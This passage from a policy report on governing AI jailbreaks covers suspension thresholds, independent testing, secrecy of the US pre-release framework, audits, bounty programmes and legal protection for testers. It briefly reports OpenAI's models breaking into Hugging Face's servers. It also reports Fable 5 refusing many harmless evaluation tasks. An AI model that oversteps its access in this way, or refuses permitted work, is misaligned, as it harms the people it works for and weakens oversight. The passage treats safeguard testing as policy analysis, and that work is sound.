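If the extra harm exceeds the users' losses by $5 million a day and the disruption costs $20 million, suspension makes sense only when the repair would take more than four days. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, the extra harm, h, is close to zero and no repair time justifies a suspension. Although nobody can estimate h precisely, the inequality shows why capability gain deserves more weight than the other criteria, and why a government should ask how long a repair will take before it orders a suspension.

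The harm to users includes lost security work. Axios reported that the loss of the two models had stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies. A measure against hacking could easily leave defenders worse off than attackers when the attackers have other models to use, which would be perverse.

Notice should have the lowest threshold because it takes little effort. A rule could require developers to tell a designated government body within a few days about any confirmed jailbreak with a capability gain above zero, even if nobody has used it. Illinois's 72-hour rule for safety incidents would not cover most of these jailbreaks. Notice would also prevent officials from first hearing about a problem from another company's chief executive, as they did in June.

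A repair deadline suits cases in the middle of the scale. It could be shorter for jailbreaks that are public or easy to use. The developer should have to show that the repair stops new variations as well as the original prompts, and should report the change in false refusals, since it can meet a deadline by blocking more harmless work.

Officials should suspend a model only when the developer can't quickly repair a critical jailbreak or refuses to repair a serious one. Refusal would cover the government's complaint about Amodei, but to act on it, officials would have to put their demand in writing, with evidence and a realistic deadline. A temporary restriction on the affected feature, or on unverified users, would often be enough. In an emergency, an official could still order an immediate shutdown, as long as someone independent reviewed the evidence within days.

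The order should also state the conditions for lifting it. The Trump administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 after an evaluation of what Lutnick called the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a statement carried by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The next developer can't tell from that phrase whether it would need a 99% block rate, a clean result from CAISI or better relations with the White House.

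## Who should run the tests, and who should see the results?

Nearly everyone who judged Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June had a stake in the result. Anthropic rated the jailbreaks of its own model, Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, and the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. Tests of frontier models often have this problem, because most people with the skill and access to run them work for a developer, sell to one or answer to a government.

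### When developers examine themselves

A developer that tests its own model chooses the attacks, decides which answers count as harmful and picks the figures to publish. Each choice can make the model look safer without anyone being dishonest. The most lenient of the five AI judges in Franco's tests counted less than a third as many jailbreaks as the strictest, and a company could report the lower figure while sincerely believing that judge to be the most accurate.

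Choosing which results to publish can mislead just as badly. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 5% of the time, and the developer runs five tests of 100 attacks each. There is a 47% chance that at least one test will show a success rate of 2% or less, and a reader who sees only that test will think the model much safer than it is.

Hiring outside testers is only a partial remedy if the developer chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by companies or vendors they select. By contrast, it notes, credible car crash tests depend on independent evaluation, and drug companies can't certify their own products. "Entirely" is too strong, since FAR.AI and Cisco have tested models already on sale, and CAISI has tested Chinese models. But the criticism is fair for most testing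 before release, when a bad result could still change the developer's plans.

Developers should take part in testing because they have versions of the model without safeguards, can start months before anyone else, and have to make the repairs. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes between outsiders who check whether a company's own tests support its conclusions and outsiders who use independent methods. Checking the company's tests is cheaper and could expose a lenient judge, but it won't find a jailbreak that the developer never looked for.

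### What outside testers can reach

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models itself, describes this access as voluntary. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and many share a single connection with a cap on its use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Even if a company makes no threats, testers know that it could respond to an embarrassing report by denying them access to its next model.

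A cap on requests can rule out even a simple test. The first round of FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 combinations of techniques on 40 requests each, or 40,000 requests per model. If several testers shared a limit of ten requests a minute, that round would take one of them almost three days even if the others sent nothing.

Some tests are also too expensive for small organisations. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. Ten could cost up to $1 million. An intelligence agency probably has some already, which is a practical reason to let the NSA run this kind of test.

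Testers don't need permission to use a model that is on sale, but they may still be unable to measure it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, describes independent evaluators' attempts to assess Fable 5 in June 2026. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that the classifiers flagged, and the switch between models appeared only in a separate log. Evaluators who connected their own software got a refusal unless they chose to retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

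| Evaluator | What happened with Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index |
| Vals AI | The model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions |
| Agents' Last Exam | The model refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Declined to run its private test because Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days |

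Fable 5's scores depended heavily on how evaluators treated its refusals. On a set of graduate-level science questions run by Vals AI, it scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 could answer in its place after a refusal. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

These were capability tests, and blocking some harmless requests was part of Anthropic's plan. A score that includes the refusals is also useful to customers because it describes the product they would get. But outsiders couldn't find out how much ability a jailbreak might unlock, because Anthropic had not publicly released the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could also make an evaluator's results out of date at any time by adjusting the classifiers.

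The ARC Prize Foundation's refusal points to a problem for any secret jailbreak benchmark. Keeping prompts for 30 days presumably helps Anthropic detect misuse, but testers who hand over private questions can't be sure the questions will stay private. A law requiring independent tests would have to solve this problem, perhaps by having developers bring their models to a closed environment like the one NIST runs. It would also need to give testers enough access to each model both with and without safeguards, and a record of which model gave each answer.

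### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing a working jailbreak lets anyone copy it, and publishing test questions lets developers train their models on them. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that detailed hacking benchmarks could show criminals how to evaluate and improve their own systems. But if testers publish nothing, customers and researchers can't tell whether a test was any good or whether every company faced the same one.

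Most of what outsiders need in order to judge a test is harmless. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | Main danger of publishing it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Working jailbreaks | Attackers copy them | Affected developers and the regulator |
| Current test questions | Developers train on them | Testers and auditors, until the questions are retired |
| Hours, attempts, access and the judge's error rates | Very little | Everyone |
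| Results, including disputed verdicts | Attackers learn which models are weak | Everyone, after a short delay for repairs if needed |
| The level of ability that triggers a government review | Developers aim just below it | Everyone, at least in general terms |

A tester can keep the questions secret and still prove later that they didn't change. Before testing starts, the tester publishes a cryptographic hash of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. When the tester retires the questions, it can show them to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. A match shows that nobody swapped the questions after seeing the results, though not that the questions were good.

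De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy wants the government to do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, time limits, the reasons for any restriction, and yearly statistics on the number of models reviewed and the outcomes.

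### The unpublished US framework

The Trump administration has disclosed far less than that. Executive Order 14409 called for a classified hacking benchmark and a voluntary framework for early government access to models. On 3 August 2026 the White House announced that the framework was complete. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the White House wouldn't publish the framework, even though only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but smaller developers and the public had no chance to comment. Campus Technology, citing Politico, says the three companies sent joint feedback and persuaded the White House not to interfere with their comparisons of model versions during development.

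The same day, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it would classify models, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing who gets early access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies left out can't find out why.

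The complaint also contrasts the government's secrecy with the disclosures that followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts. This is good evidence that a company can reveal a lot about a serious security failure within weeks, but weaker evidence for independent oversight, because OpenAI invited the two organisations to take part.

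The lawsuit has produced very little so far. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government released 132 pages in September, almost entirely blacked out. The pages did show that two senior White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, were involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement that month. But on 30 October the government refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms.

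The refusal came with a list of what the government was holding back. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counts 60 pages in 30 records:

- a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as its record of the framework's legal authority
- 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

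The government says disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. One exemption it cites for the framework applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official position in August. Officials may have since classified all or part of the document. Seven pages leave little room for test questions that would help a hacker, though they could include a sensitive threshold. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed.

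The secrecy could also affect who can test American models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK's AI Security Institute could lose early access, even though it found the best-documented jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

### Independent assessors for the government's tests

Under the executive order, the director of the NSA helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering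 Institute, which already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity.

An assessor would evaluate the developer's models for the agencies, which would still make the final decision. Federal approval of cloud services works similarly. The centres don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess, because their contracts restrict outside work. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

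This would make the assessors independent of developers but much less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing and funding the people who check one of its own agencies. The order's benchmark measures hacking ability, so an assessor could confirm the result without learning whether the safeguards work. To learn that, the government would have to add a safeguard test to the assessors' task.

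CAISI would be an obvious place to run one, but its independence is also in doubt. De Mooy writes that, days after the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments. CAISI did publish reports on two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction may have covered only American ones. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A test result is less credible if the testers answer to politicians who are in a dispute with the developer.

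The federation's September memo would rely on private auditors instead, partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. A new federal body would accredit the auditors and assign them to developers, so that no company could shop around for a lenient one. Industry fees would pay for the system, but they would be voluntary, and the companies with the worst safeguards have the least reason to opt in. Congress could make participation a condition of selling to the government.

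### What an Illinois audit could find

The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will check, among other things, whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework.

For jailbreaks, an auditor could start with a promise in the framework, such as having outside experts attack each new model before release. The auditor could check contracts and logs to see whether the experts did the work, how long they had and whether they finished before the release. The auditor could then regrade a sample of the answers, and even a small sample could reveal lenient grading. If the company had wrongly marked 5% of its transcripts as safe, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of the misgraded transcripts about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

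Checking whether a developer followed its own framework would be much less useful if the framework promised only a weak test, such as 100 old prompts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, in addition to verifying its claims. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A yearly review of documents would presumably be near the bottom. Developers release new models every few months, so a model could be released and replaced between two yearly audits.

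### Reporting a jailbreak from outside

Audits and official tests are arranged in advance, but anyone with an account may come across a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people who do often have no safe way to report it. Several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Google suggests using the feedback buttons in its product, but users who do so get no acknowledgement and have no way to describe the method.

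The confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes are broad. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". If a jailbreak works on both companies' models, someone who has reported it to one may not be free to warn the other, or a government. People who won't sign can keep quiet, or they can publish or sell the jailbreak, which makes everyone less safe.

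Some confidentiality is justified, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, because criminals could use a jailbreak published before it is fixed. Once the fix works, there is much less reason for secrecy. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that looser terms are possible. Finders sign no agreement, can tell other affected companies, and can publish after coordinating the date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because of the pressure it faced after the June shutdown.

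Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from accepting reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help victims prove negligence. A developer might leave a report unanswered for this reason, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any company did so. A legal duty to acknowledge reports would remove the advantage of ignoring them.

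Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by rules that the people reporting can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish the rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include the overruled decisions in published statistics.

In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would take jailbreak reports year-round. It would verify the finder's identity, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. The developers would have a limited time to fix the problem. After that, the clearinghouse would help the finder publish, pay them a reward from a fund the developers contributed to, and report how long each fix took.

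Software security has had something similar since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center, at the Software Engineering Institute, which the federation suggests as an assessor, takes reports of flaws and coordinates repairs among the affected companies. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that process, but it still depends on developers choosing to respond.

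A clearinghouse for jailbreaks would face two problems. A store of working jailbreaks for every major model would be a valuable target for thieves, so the clearinghouse would need very good security. And a deadline for publication makes sense only if a repair is possible. Nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so for those models the clearinghouse might have to publish a jailbreak's severity but never its method.

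### Legal protection for testers

Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks the developer's terms of use, even when the tester means to report the result. Many companies promise not to take action against people who look for ordinary security flaws in good faith, a protection known as a safe harbour. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this protection may not cover jailbreaks, because developers often exclude them from the programmes it applies to. Terms of use have already limited public testing, and MLCommons left closed models out of its benchmark partly because of them.

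A useful safe harbour would explicitly cover jailbreaks. It would protect testers from account bans as well as lawsuits, because a ban stops the research just as effectively. It would need conditions, such as requiring testers to report promptly and not share dangerous answers. A company's promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies, so full protection would take legislation.

Protecting testers also conflicts with one of the better defences against misuse, banning people who attempt jailbreaks. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to be a researcher, attackers would do the same. Registering testers before they start would let a developer keep banning everyone else, at least if someone other than the developer decides who may register.
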